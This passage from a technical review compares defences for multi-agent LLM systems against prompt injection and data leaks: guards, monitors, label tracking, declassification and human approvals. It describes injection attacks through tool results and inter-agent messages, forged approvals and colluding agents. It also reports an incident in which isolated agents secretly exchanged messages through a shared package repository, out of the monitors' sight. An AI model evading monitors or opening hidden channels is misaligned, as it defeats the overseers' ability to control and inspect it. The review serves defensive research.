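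How a guard works also affects the results. Kachuee and colleagues ran their own version of FIDES, which hid both tool results and other agents' messages from the planner. With this version, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases on ACIArena and in none on AgentLeak, compared with 11.0% and 5.0% with MAS-Guard. But FIDES stopped few of the attacks on one of the two single-agent benchmarks, and on the other it cut accuracy on harmless questions from 81.3% to 49.1%.

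Kachuee and colleagues report the completion rate for harmless tasks only for the full system, so it's unclear which layer causes more needless blocks. The rate fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 50.7% to 50.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 59.0% to 58.4% with Grok-4.3. The contracts cause some needless blocks, as in one harmless AgentLeak case where they blocked a request that contained only permitted fields. They don't measure delay, but the system layer has a limit of 45 seconds per event, after which it lets the message through unchecked.

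### Policies taken from the answer key

Another problem with the AgentLeak result is that Kachuee and colleagues built each contract from the scenario's lists of allowed and forbidden fields, which the benchmark also uses to determine what counts as a leak. The guard still had to recognise those fields in free text, but it didn't have to work out which ones were sensitive.

This evaluation is circular because the policy under test comes from the labels used to grade it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a test can establish. In the system it describes, a Supervisor routes each task, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of email headers. An authorisation check in front of the Executor requires a signed token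 for the task and a policy that permits the action. The study used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forges approvals. The authorisation check blocked every unsafe action, all of which ran without it. But the policy just copied each task's safe or unsafe label.

Let *y* be the correct verdict on an action, *P* the policy's verdict and *D* the system's decision. Then

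Pr(D ≠ y) ≤ Pr(D ≠ P) + Pr(P ≠ y).

Pr(D ≠ P) is the rate at which the system fails to enforce its policy, and Pr(P ≠ y) is the rate at which the policy itself is wrong. Copying the policy from the labels makes Pr(P ≠ y) zero. The perfect result therefore shows that the Executor obeyed the policy, but not that the system could recognise an unsafe action without the labels.

To address this, Safin and colleagues wrote a second policy by hand. It lists which actions are allowed on which resources and has no access to the labels. Again, no unsafe action ran. This rules out the policy simply copying the labels, but the same group wrote the tasks and the policy, and the policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The type of action and the resource were apparently enough to tell safe tasks from unsafe ones. They wouldn't be enough for the Titan email, where the same action is harmless or harmful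 depending on whether a non-disclosure agreement is still in force.

In another attack, the Researcher retrieved a document claiming that the task already had approval. The Validator treated this claim as suspicious and rejected many legitimate tasks. The false-positive rate was 49.1% with the label-derived policy, 46.3% with the independent policy and 59.3% with no authorisation check. Neither policy caused these errors, because the authorisation check can only stop an action that the Validator has approved. The differences between these rates mean little because results varied widely between runs, and the 95% confidence interval around 49.1% extends from 28% to 70%. Adding a model that removed false claims of approval before the Validator read them cut the rate to 7.4%.

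The study offers little direct comparison between checks inside and outside the agents, though its results seem to favour the outside ones. The forged approvals excluded the Validator's judgement by design. With the planted document, the Validator stopped every unsafe action, so the authorisation check had none left to stop. The best evidence for the outside check comes from the runs with the added model, where the Validator wrongly approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, about one per run, and the authorisation check stopped them.

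Safin and colleagues also tested the token and the policy separately, in one run of the tasks, against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every attack. The token alone stopped none, because a signature can show who approved an action but not whether they should have approved it.

### A monitor that acts while the agent is writing

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) makes the strongest case for a guard inside each agent. It studies credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that one agent reads from a file and a later agent repeats.

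A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. In ordinary prose, several tokens are usually plausible. When the model copies a key from its context, the next token becomes almost certain, so the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p log p, falls. PRISM watches for this change and for text that looks like a credential. At each step *t*, it combines 16 such features, **f**ₜ, into a risk score between 0 and 1:

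rₜ = σ(**w** · **f**ₜ + b),

where **w** and b are learned weights and σ is the logistic function. If the score is low, the token passes. At a medium score, PRISM masks the token, and at a high score it stops the output. It then compares hashes of the finished text with hashes of registered secrets, in case any fragments got through.

Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM on 2,000 tasks in which four agents shared one growing context. Each agent ran on a different small model and had its own monitor.

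| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret |
|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| Language model judging finished text | 63.1% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 49.3% |
| Pattern scanner (detect-secrets) | 43.3% |
| Trained tagger on finished text | 15.0% |
| PRISM | 0.0% |

The reported recall of 0.712 seems to conflict with zero leaks. But for nearly every defence, recall equals the fall in the leak rate in percentage points, which suggests that the researchers divided by all tasks instead of only those that would have leaked. If they did, PRISM stopped every leak. But if all tasks counted as positives, there were no clean tasks on which to measure wrongful blocking, so the perfect precision reported for every defence means little. PRISM left 89.3% of task outputs unchanged, but this doesn't measure whether the agents completed their tasks.

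PRISM works well because a monitor can recognise a credential from its form, without knowing which department it came from. The same signals would probably miss "Titan" and "improved login security", which are ordinary language. Leakage here also means that the exact secret appears in the final output, so paraphrases don't count.

The design may not need to run inside the agent. In a smaller test, a version that used only features of the text leaked in 1.4% of tasks, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the model's probabilities. A monitor between the agents could read the same text, although it would act later. The final comparison with registered secrets also relies on a list from outside the agent.

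### Guards that read more of an agent's work

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) compared guards that read different amounts of an agent's work. They simulated a finance company with seven specialist agents, a router and a gate that approves or rejects actions. Each of the 12 scenarios had 100 queries, half of which triggered an attack. The attacks involved one compromised specialist, several colluding ones, corrupted shared information, or changes that took effect later.

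The prompt defence repeated safety instructions. LlamaFirewall checked each proposed tool call before it ran, and ToolSafe also read the history before the call. IntegrityGuard read a specialist's whole run, including its task, tool results and answer, before the answer reached the orchestrator. The table averages the results across the four kinds of attack. The times appear to be in seconds.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless queries handled | Time per query | Relative token cost |
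|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 99% | 51 | 508 |
| Prompt only | 64% | 99% | 51 | 510 |
| Before each tool call (LlamaFirewall) | 42% | 73% | 58 | 582 |
| At each step (ToolSafe) | 61% | 93% | 71 | 510 |
| Whole run of one agent (IntegrityGuard) | 13% | 71% | 39 | 716 |

IntegrityGuard stopped the most attacks but failed on 29% of harmless queries. Its time per query was low, probably because the runs it blocked ended early.

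Rahman and colleagues conclude that a defence must examine the full execution trace. However, IntegrityGuard reads one specialist's trace at a time, so its success supports giving a guard more of one agent's history, not sharing information between agents. It did well even against corrupted shared information, with only 4.7% of attacks succeeding. It did worse when a single specialist understated a risk rating. Half of those attacks succeeded, compared with 36% under LlamaFirewall.

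The guards also checked for different things. IntegrityGuard checked for changed subjects, contradictions between evidence and answer, and obedience to planted instructions. The first two closely match the attacks, which redirected accounts and altered numbers. In a separate test that changed only how much context IntegrityGuard received, more context generally helped, but not steadily.

Rahman and colleagues also measure how far damage spreads. They compare each attacked run with a clean run of the same query, score how much each agent's output changed, and calculate

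harm amplification = total change across all agents / total change in the attacked agents.

The ratio was 3.9 with one compromised specialist and no defence, and IntegrityGuard reduced it to 2.9. Part of this is probably ordinary variation, because two clean runs of the same query would also differ.

### Four defences at the boundaries between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences, separately and together, in their system of six agents that analyse financial documents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 kinds of prompt injection, ran them on three models from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the models.

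| Defence added to safety prompts | Injection in user input | In tool results | In messages between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising text at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
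| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the combination cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. An average of the category rates, weighted by the number of attacks in each, reproduces the 31.2% but gives 3.2% for the combination.

The defences mostly complement one another, and the detector that watches traffic across the whole system did best against attacks through the orchestrator. This suggests that seeing more of the traffic helps when the sign of an attack is an unusual sequence of messages. But the detector also uses a different method from the other defences, and no test ran any of these checks inside an agent.

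Some results are puzzling. The sanitiser inspects every message that enters or leaves an agent, yet it had no effect on injection in messages between agents. Signing cut those attacks by 91%, although an agent that has absorbed a planted instruction would normally put a valid signature on its own messages. The signing result makes more sense if the testers inserted unsigned messages directly, but it would then be weak evidence about agents that unknowingly pass on bad instructions. The testers also refined their attacks against the safety prompts but not against the four defences, which biases the comparison in favour of the defences.

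The combination added 225 milliseconds to a workflow with 15 messages, an increase of 4.7%. The sanitiser's classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of harmless workflows of this length would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). Paul and Nandy don't report how many harmless tasks the system completed.

### The same tracker with and without shared labels

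*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of shared labels. It uses CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and labels are tracked as the program runs. In one configuration, each agent has its own CaMeL and the labels stop at the agent's boundary. In the other, called multi-CaMeL, the labels continue into the next agent. For each combination of model and configuration, the tests used 949 tasks with planted instructions.

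On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Separate CaMeLs therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement without sharing labels between agents. The remaining 0.2% is only about two attacks per model, so the advantage of multi-CaMeL could be chance. However, every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs succeeded because an agent treated untrusted data from another agent as trusted. Shared labels should prevent this failure, which makes it better evidence for sharing than the difference in success rates. An attacker who knew about this gap could target it, so the 0.2% may understate the risk.

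These attacks concern integrity, so the experiment doesn't show how often shared labels would stop an accidental leak such as the Titan email. Measuring that would require a similar test with confidentiality labels and no attacker.

### What each experiment isolates

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Left confounded or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kachuee and colleagues | Guard on each agent, contracts between agents, or both | Agent model and test cases | Location, information and coverage: only the contracts listed permitted data and covered messages between agents |
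| Safin and colleagues | Authorisation check on or off; source of the policy | Agents, tasks and attacks | Inside against outside judgement: one attack disabled the Validator, and the other left the outside check almost nothing to stop |
| Tapwal and colleagues | Defence; features available to PRISM | Agents and main set of tasks | Timing and method; no version of PRISM ran outside the agents |
| Rahman and colleagues | Four guards and no guard; context size for one guard | Agents, queries and starting data | How much each guard read and what it looked for |
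| Paul and Nandy | Four boundary defences, alone and together | Agents and attack texts | Method and breadth of view; no version of the checks ran inside an agent |
| *Can CaMeLs Talk?* | Whether labels cross between agents | Tracking method and benchmark | Placement, because the tracker was outside the model both times; accidental leaks |

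## Label creep and the release of labels

A join can tighten a label but never loosen it. If a system joins labels over each agent's whole context, restrictive labels spread from agent to agent until the checks block harmless actions. Security researchers call this label creep. A designer can slow it by changing how the agents exchange work, or can give someone the authority to relax a label.

### Six tool calls, one of them sensitive

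Suppose a manager asks three agents to plan a training day. The finance agent calculates the budget from the salary database and reports it to the manager. The research agent finds a venue, and the outreach agent then writes to the venue. The task takes six tool calls, and only the first reads sensitive data.

| Tool call, in order | Agents talk directly | A routing agent passes on all results | The routing agent also writes the instructions |
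|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finance reads the salary database | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 2. Finance calculates the budget | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 3. Research searches for venues | Public | Public | Sensitive |
| 4. Research checks prices | Public | Public | Sensitive |
| 5. Outreach looks up the venue's address | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 6. Outreach emails the venue | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive |
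| Calls under a sensitive label | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When the agents talk directly, research and outreach never receive anything from finance, so their labels stay public. When a routing agent passes the messages instead, it reads finance's report before sending it to the manager, so the router's label becomes sensitive. When the router later passes research's choice of venue to outreach, the message has the router's label, and outreach inherits it. In the last column, the router also tells each worker what to do when its turn comes, so even research inherits the label.

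If the policy bars sensitive text from leaving the company, the software blocks the email to the venue, even though the email contains no salary information. The order of the work also matters. If research and outreach had finished before finance started, then in all three arrangements only finance's two calls would have been sensitive.

### A simulation of different layouts

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect on a large scale without running any language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls need the output of others. They divided the calls at random among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that receives sensitive content stays sensitive, and nothing in the simulation can relax a label.

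Their measure of lost usefulness for a task τ on a layout G is

L(τ, G) = calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label / all calls.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because sensitive calls count in any layout. Gregory and colleagues therefore subtract the loss on an ideal layout, which directly links all pairs of agents that need to exchange results, and no others. The table shows the remaining, or excess, loss for tasks with four sensitive calls. The other two columns are calculated.

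| Layout | Links | Excess loss, in percentage points | Extra sensitive calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (every agent linked to every other) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 5 | about 3 | 0.6 |
| Hierarchy (two managers and a supervisor) | 7 | about 4 | 0.8 |
| Star (one orchestrator in the middle) | 5 | about 5 | 1 |

The choice of layout therefore affects about one call in 20, while the four sensitive calls alone account for a 20% loss. The figure for the star is probably too low for systems with a real orchestrator agent. The simulated orchestrator passes on results, but it doesn't pass its own context to a worker when it assigns a new job. It therefore resembles the middle arrangement in the training-day example more than the last one.

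Density, the share of possible links that exist, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the loss. In dense networks, results usually go straight to the agent that needs them, without tainting other agents on the way. The correlation comes from only nine layouts, and the hierarchy doesn't fit. It is less dense than the star (0.25 versus 0.33) but has less excess loss, perhaps because two workers under the same manager can exchange results without involving the rest of the system.

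Using more agents reduced the total loss, since each agent's context holds its labels separately. But Gregory and colleagues measure the burden of enforcement by the number of links, which rises from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. As a compromise, they suggest sparser random networks, which they say can approach the mesh's performance with 70% fewer links on average. However, the five-agent random network they tested happened to have seven of the 10 possible links, only 30% fewer than the mesh.

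Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one banking agent that handles all of a company's financial data, also reduced the loss in every layout. This helped the ideal layout most, so the gap between it and layouts such as the star grew.

Both measures are rough. The loss counts every call that has a sensitive label, even if no policy would block it. In the training-day example, the routing agent makes two more calls sensitive, but the policy may stop only the email. The number of links is also a poor measure of overhead for a monitor built into the software that delivers messages, because that monitor already covers any new link. Its overhead depends more on the number of messages.

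### A central agent and a central monitor

The star does badly because the component in the middle is an agent. A monitor can be in the same position without spreading labels. When the routing agent forwards research's message, it writes new text after reading the salary report, and that text could contain something from the report. A monitor such as FORGE delivers research's message unchanged and records the label it already had. If ℓ(m) is the label of a message and ℓ(H) is the label of everything the router has read, then

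label after the routing agent = ℓ(m) ⊔ ℓ(H),

label after the monitor = ℓ(m).

A company can therefore send every message through one component and still get the mesh's result, as long as the component adds nothing of its own to what the agents read. FORGE explains its denials, and an explanation based on one agent's history could carry information to another agent. The content checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives no explanation with its verdict, to avoid such leaks. *APPA* keeps a separate label for each line of work but one shared log of completed actions, so a rule can refer to what another agent has done without giving both agents the same label.

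A central agent can also avoid taking on labels by not reading what it forwards. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can return its result in a sealed, labelled container, and the coordinating agent takes on the label only if it looks inside. FIDES hides data in variables for the same reason. The routing agent could forward finance's report to the manager this way, but if it needed the budget to choose a venue, it would have to read the report and take on its label.

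For such cases, *APPA* has temporary child branches:

1. The agent starts a child with a copy of its own context and label. It fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, a number within set limits, or an item from a list.
2. The child reads the restricted data, which tightens only the child's label.
3. The software checks that the child's answer has the right form, passes it to the parent and discards the child's context.
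4. The parent keeps its old label only if the company's policy allows that for answers of this form.

A child agent could read finance's report and tell the routing agent only whether the venue is affordable. This still releases a little information, as the yes-or-no answers in FIDES do, and a hijacked child agent could give a false answer.

The APPA paper tests the system on Bench-Corp, its own set of 20 corporate tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the agent completed 88% of its runs. This fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% when blocked agents no longer received suggestions for getting past the block. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. The results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because Bench-Corp was designed to test this kind of recovery.

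### Who may relax a label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to release selected sensitive information, and that conservative restrictions can prevent them from finishing such tasks. Reading more data can't lift these restrictions, because each new item can only tighten the label. Declassification permits specified releases of sensitive information.

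Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for releasing information by what a program may release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. In their example, a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, but no rule restricts who chooses the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and eventually get the whole number, although each release obeys the rule.

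The decentralised label model answers the question of who by letting each owner relax its own restriction. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain why this isn't enough when an attacker can influence the owner's program. They use a one-line example:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret and anyone can read *y*. An attacker who can change *x* decides whether the program releases the secret, and one who can change *z*, perhaps by getting another secret copied into it, decides what the program releases. A declassification is *robust* if the attacker can do neither. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer only has to check that the releases are acceptable when nobody interferes.

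For agents, *x* could be the decision to publish a file and *z* the file's contents. Suppose R&D's agent may release R&D's data. A prompt injection could cause the agent to publish the Titan log entry, or to copy the entry into a harmless file that it is about to publish. In both cases the authorised agent releases the data, so a rule about who may release R&D's data would allow it.

*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes robust declassification as more suitable than noninterference for programs meant to disclose information. But robust declassification is too strict for much ordinary work, because it doesn't let untrusted data influence a release. If Marco emails Alex to ask for the quarterly sales, any decision to send them depends on Marco's email, which is untrusted. Myers and colleagues therefore add *endorsement*, an explicit step that marks chosen untrusted data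 as trusted. Alex could read Marco's request and endorse it, and the agent could then act on it. A bad endorsement gives an attacker some influence over the release.

Robustness also doesn't stop well-meaning mistakes. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that, under robustness, any leak counts as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. The Titan case has no attacker, so releasing the codename would count as robust, and the company needs a separate rule about who may receive the codename.

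### Asking a person each time

Many agents leave the decision to the user. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat can run read-only tools on its own but asks for approval before other tool calls. A person may know things that no label records, but frequent requests lead to careless approvals, and the agent has to wait for each answer.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the burden by counting the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. They also report the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals, where *k* = 0 means nobody had to step in. Their planner, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and is designed to reduce the number of approvals in three ways.

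- The description of each tool includes its policy, and the agent knows the label of its own context, so it can choose steps that will pass the checks.
- The agent has to write a plan before it opens a variable that contains untrusted text. The plan must explain why opening it is necessary and list the tool calls that will follow.
- The agent can ask the user to endorse the text once instead of approving every later action. If an email contains a to-do list with 10 items, one endorsement can replace 10 approvals.

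The agent can also skip the endorsement. In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link. The agent planned no consequential actions after reading the untrusted text, so it opened the variables and finished the task without interrupting the user.

The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Planner | GPT-5: approvals | GPT-5: completed without a person | GPT-4o: approvals | GPT-4o: completed without a person |
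|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| Joins labels, asks only if a check fails | 40.4 | 43.4% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
| FIDES, asks only if a check fails | 41.3 | 57.1% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 23.8 | 42.5% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia interrupted the user about once in every 11 completed tasks, and FIDES about once in every two. With unlimited approvals, they completed almost the same share of tasks, 80.0% and 78.9%. With o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES. But with GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without human intervention. This contradicts Kolluri and colleagues' claim that Prudentia needed fewer approvals than every alternative.

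Planning also costs more. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents in Prudentia, depending on the type of task, and 1.5 to 3.3 cents in FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce the added cost.

The experiment had no human participants. The researchers ran the tasks without attacks, counted how often the software would have asked the user for approval, and assumed the user would always say yes. The experiment therefore measured how many decisions a person would face, but not how well they would decide. Replacing 10 separate approvals with one endorsement also cuts the user's chances to notice a malicious instruction from 10 to one, even if the user would have read most of the 10 requests carelessly.

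Prudentia doesn't let the user declassify data for later use. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether private information may be released often depends on the situation, and they think approving individual tool calls accounts for that better. But under their either-or rule for sending data out, a trusted decision is enough. If Alex endorses Marco's email, the agent's context stays trusted, and the agent could then send Marco the sales preview from Priya without asking again. Endorsing a request as trusted can therefore also permit the release of a secret.

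### Where to authorise a release

The argument for putting releases in a shared layer is that if every agent can relax labels, an attacker only has to fool one of them. Sabelfeld and Sands note that giving the power of release to particular parts of a system can ensure that no other part releases further information. Agents may then send restricted data to the public only through the releasing component.

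A shared layer can also limit what each permission covers. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works only once and is tied to one actor, one destination, one exact payload and the current version of the policy. In *APPA*, permission likewise covers one exact tool call and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent can't reuse the permission for a different message. One-time permission wouldn't stop the attacker who collects card digits, because each request is new. The layer also has to keep a record of earlier releases. In APPA, a rule can use the shared log to allow an action only if it hasn't happened before.

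The objection is that the layer has the labels but not the reasons behind them. R&D knows whether the Titan agreement has expired and whether a customer already knows about the project, but a component that only compares labels doesn't have that information. Fixed rules can settle some cases. SafeFlow, for instance, releases a held action if the task requires it and the destination is authorised. Dai and colleagues report that SafeFlow wrongly blocked 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark. But a fixed rule can't account for the end of a confidentiality agreement unless someone records it.

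This is a good reason to leave the decision with the owner, but the owner's agent doesn't have to carry it out. R&D can decide that the codename may go to a particular customer. The shared layer then checks that the decision came from R&D, that it covers this text and this recipient, and that nobody has used it before. APPA divides the work this way. A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve a call, and the monitor limits what each may approve. The monitor can also collect approvals from several parties. A sidecar at the point where the email leaves could make the same checks.

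Owners can still misjudge combinations of records, as in the Lisbon example. A shared layer with a rule for such combinations could refer the question to someone responsible for both records.

Label creep means an agent has to ask more owners for approval, because every unnecessary label adds an owner. In the training-day example, if a routing agent had read the salary report, finance would have to approve an email to a hotel.

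## What a shared layer can miss, and what fails with it

A shared layer can miss data that an agent sends over a channel the layer doesn't cover, and a fault in the layer affects every agent that depends on it. The case for a shared layer therefore depends on the layer being reliable and observing every relevant flow.

### Channels outside the layer

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The board was inside a shared package repository that the agents used to install software.

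A monitor in the software that normally delivers messages between agents would have missed these messages because they bypassed that software. FORGE's guarantee likewise covers only the actions that FORGE intercepts. The incident shows that a channel can exist where the designers believed there was none, but not how often agents doing office work would find one.

One option is to enforce the rules lower down, in the network or the operating system, which an agent has to use whatever channel it chooses. In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI describes two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent's code runs) and one around the wider cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. Changing these services seems the most relevant measure to the message board,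 since the agents already had no direct internet access and the repository was a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI gives no test results for the new controls.

Network rules can close a channel or limit who uses it, but determining whether the data in a permitted connection came from a restricted file requires labels.

### Labels from a program's side effects

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that assigns labels by watching what a program does. Most monitors for agents check structured tool calls, whose effects are known in advance. But a coding agent can run any command or script, and it may be hard to tell from a command's text which files it will read.

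Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, so the command's changes don't yet affect the real files, and a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Tether records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or make a connection. It infers simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from these calls and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

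Sistla and colleagues give an example with a sensitive inventory file and a harmless status report.

1. The agent uploads the report to an outside site. The report is public, so Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether observes one file being read and another being written, infers a copy, and labels the report sensitive.
3. The agent runs the upload command from step 1 again. Tether blocks it.

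A check on the text of the command would give the same answer in steps 1 and 3. Tether's answer changes because it keeps a label σ(f) for each file *f*, and a label T for everything the agent has read. Leaving out some details, the rules are

read *f*: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f),

copy *f* to *g*: σ(g) becomes σ(f),

write to *g* from the agent's context: σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T.

Copying a file doesn't change T, because the contents never enter the agent's context. An agent can therefore move a sensitive file without tainting its later work, much as FIDES allows with variables. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed from the first to the second, even if none did.

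If the Titan log entry were in a labelled file, marketing's agent would raise T by reading it, and a suitable policy would block the customer email however the agent worded it. Label creep remains a problem because these rules never lower T.

### What Tether's figures cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. In one version, they also gave the reviewing model Tether's policy and labels.

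| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked, of 199 | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked, of 145 | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 | 2.3% | 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 173 | 35.3% | 142 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 | 14.7% | 143 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of the harmless runs overall. The reviewing model still blocked fewer attacks when given the same policy, but it had less evidence, because it judged the proposed command while Tether observed the command's effects. On LinuxArena, the model with the policy missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

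Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 were requests to outside sites that the task hadn't declared. The other 17 came from reading sensitive files, often by accident. For example, a search through every folder also opens the sensitive files, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents. If 1% of runs contained attacks, only about 18% of Tether's blocks would be correct at these rates.

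All these figures are for "in-scope" runs, in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. The scope excludes three kinds of activity:

- processes that continue in the background after a command finishes;
- database queries, whose internal data flows Tether doesn't follow;
- purely semantic attacks, such as a harmful change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

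The excluded part is large. Sistla and colleagues say that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would require a model to inspect their content. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. If these are all percentages of each benchmark's total runs, which the paper doesn't make clear, only about 36% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 6% of LinuxArena runs were fully in scope. Tether can refuse background processes and database connections, but Sistla and colleagues don't report how much harmless work this stricter policy would block.

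The policy may also fit the benchmarks unusually well, because the researchers refined it by testing drafts on benchmark runs. A recorded agent also can't react to a block, a limitation that a smaller test with a live attacking agent partly addresses. The attacker's success rate was 40% against an early version of Tether and fell to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing. Moving enforcement into the operating system therefore doesn't guarantee complete coverage, but a gap there is easier to identify and repair than a model's misjudgement.

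Sistla and colleagues tested only single agents and left groups of agents to future work. Under their rules, uploading a file doesn't change the label of the service that receives it. So if R&D's agent put the log entry on an approved file server and marketing's agent downloaded it, marketing's copy would get the server's label instead of R&D's. Tether can follow data from file to file on one machine, but agents on separate machines would need a way to share labels.

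### Agents that belong to someone else

Nobody can trace system calls on a computer they don't control. Suppose marketing sends a draft customer email to a translation agency whose agent exposes only the messages it receives and returns. Tran and colleagues suggest placing a sidecar at the boundary of such an agent. This requires no access to the agent's internals. The sidecar can check whether the agency may read the draft before sending it, and label the translation when it comes back.

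The company can't see how the agent produced its answer, so the safe choice is again to join the labels of everything sent to it. If m₁, …, mₙ are the messages the company has sent, then

label(reply) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ) ⊔ label(agency),

where the last term is a default label for anything from the agency, such as "untrusted". The translation then keeps the draft's restrictions. So does every later translation, unless the company trusts the agency to keep separate jobs apart.

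This label protects the reply, but not the draft once the agency has it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not show what outside services do with data after it leaves the company. The agency's agent could pass the text to a subcontractor, and no message back to the company would show it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that most general defences for agents assume that tools do what their interfaces specify. The company can therefore enforce its policy only up to the decision to send data to an outside agent. After that, it has to rely on a contract or the agency's own controls.

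The agency may also add its own confidential data, which only the agency can label. A malicious sender could hide or fake this information, so Tran and colleagues propose that senders attach verifiable labels in an agreed format. The company would still have to trust the agency to label its data correctly.

### A common point of attack

An attacker who alters a shared layer's policy file could weaken every agent, whereas altering one agent's own rules weakens only that agent. Deleting a pattern from Uber's shared blocklist, for example, would expose every agent that relies on it.

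Tran and colleagues keep the control plane, which distributes the policies, out of the agents' reach. Signatures would also protect against changes in transit, because a sidecar could reject any policy the security team hadn't signed. Version numbers would let the sidecar reject outdated policies and let administrators see what had changed and restore an earlier version. Neither measure would block a bad policy signed by an authorised person.

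Tether has a partial answer to that problem. A policy writer can mark some policies as required, and an action then needs the approval of all of them:

allow(a) = local(a) ∧ required₁(a) ∧ … ∧ requiredₘ(a).

A careless local rule can't override a required one. Sistla and colleagues also used Lean to prove that their policy preserves seven properties, for example that secret data never goes to an outside host. A company could refuse to install any new version of its policy that can't be proved to preserve such properties. It would still have to protect the required policies and the list of properties, but these change less often than ordinary rules, and fewer people need permission to edit them. The proofs assume that Tether has inferred the program's actions correctly.

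Policies depend on labels, and a labelling mistake can spread as widely as a policy mistake. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that deployments are most likely to fail where software first assigns labels, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough. They also tested one defence that runs outside the model, and it held against one attack designed with it in mind, on one small model. That result does not show that such defences would withstand stronger attacks or protect more capable agents. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds similar tools.

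### A store worth breaking into

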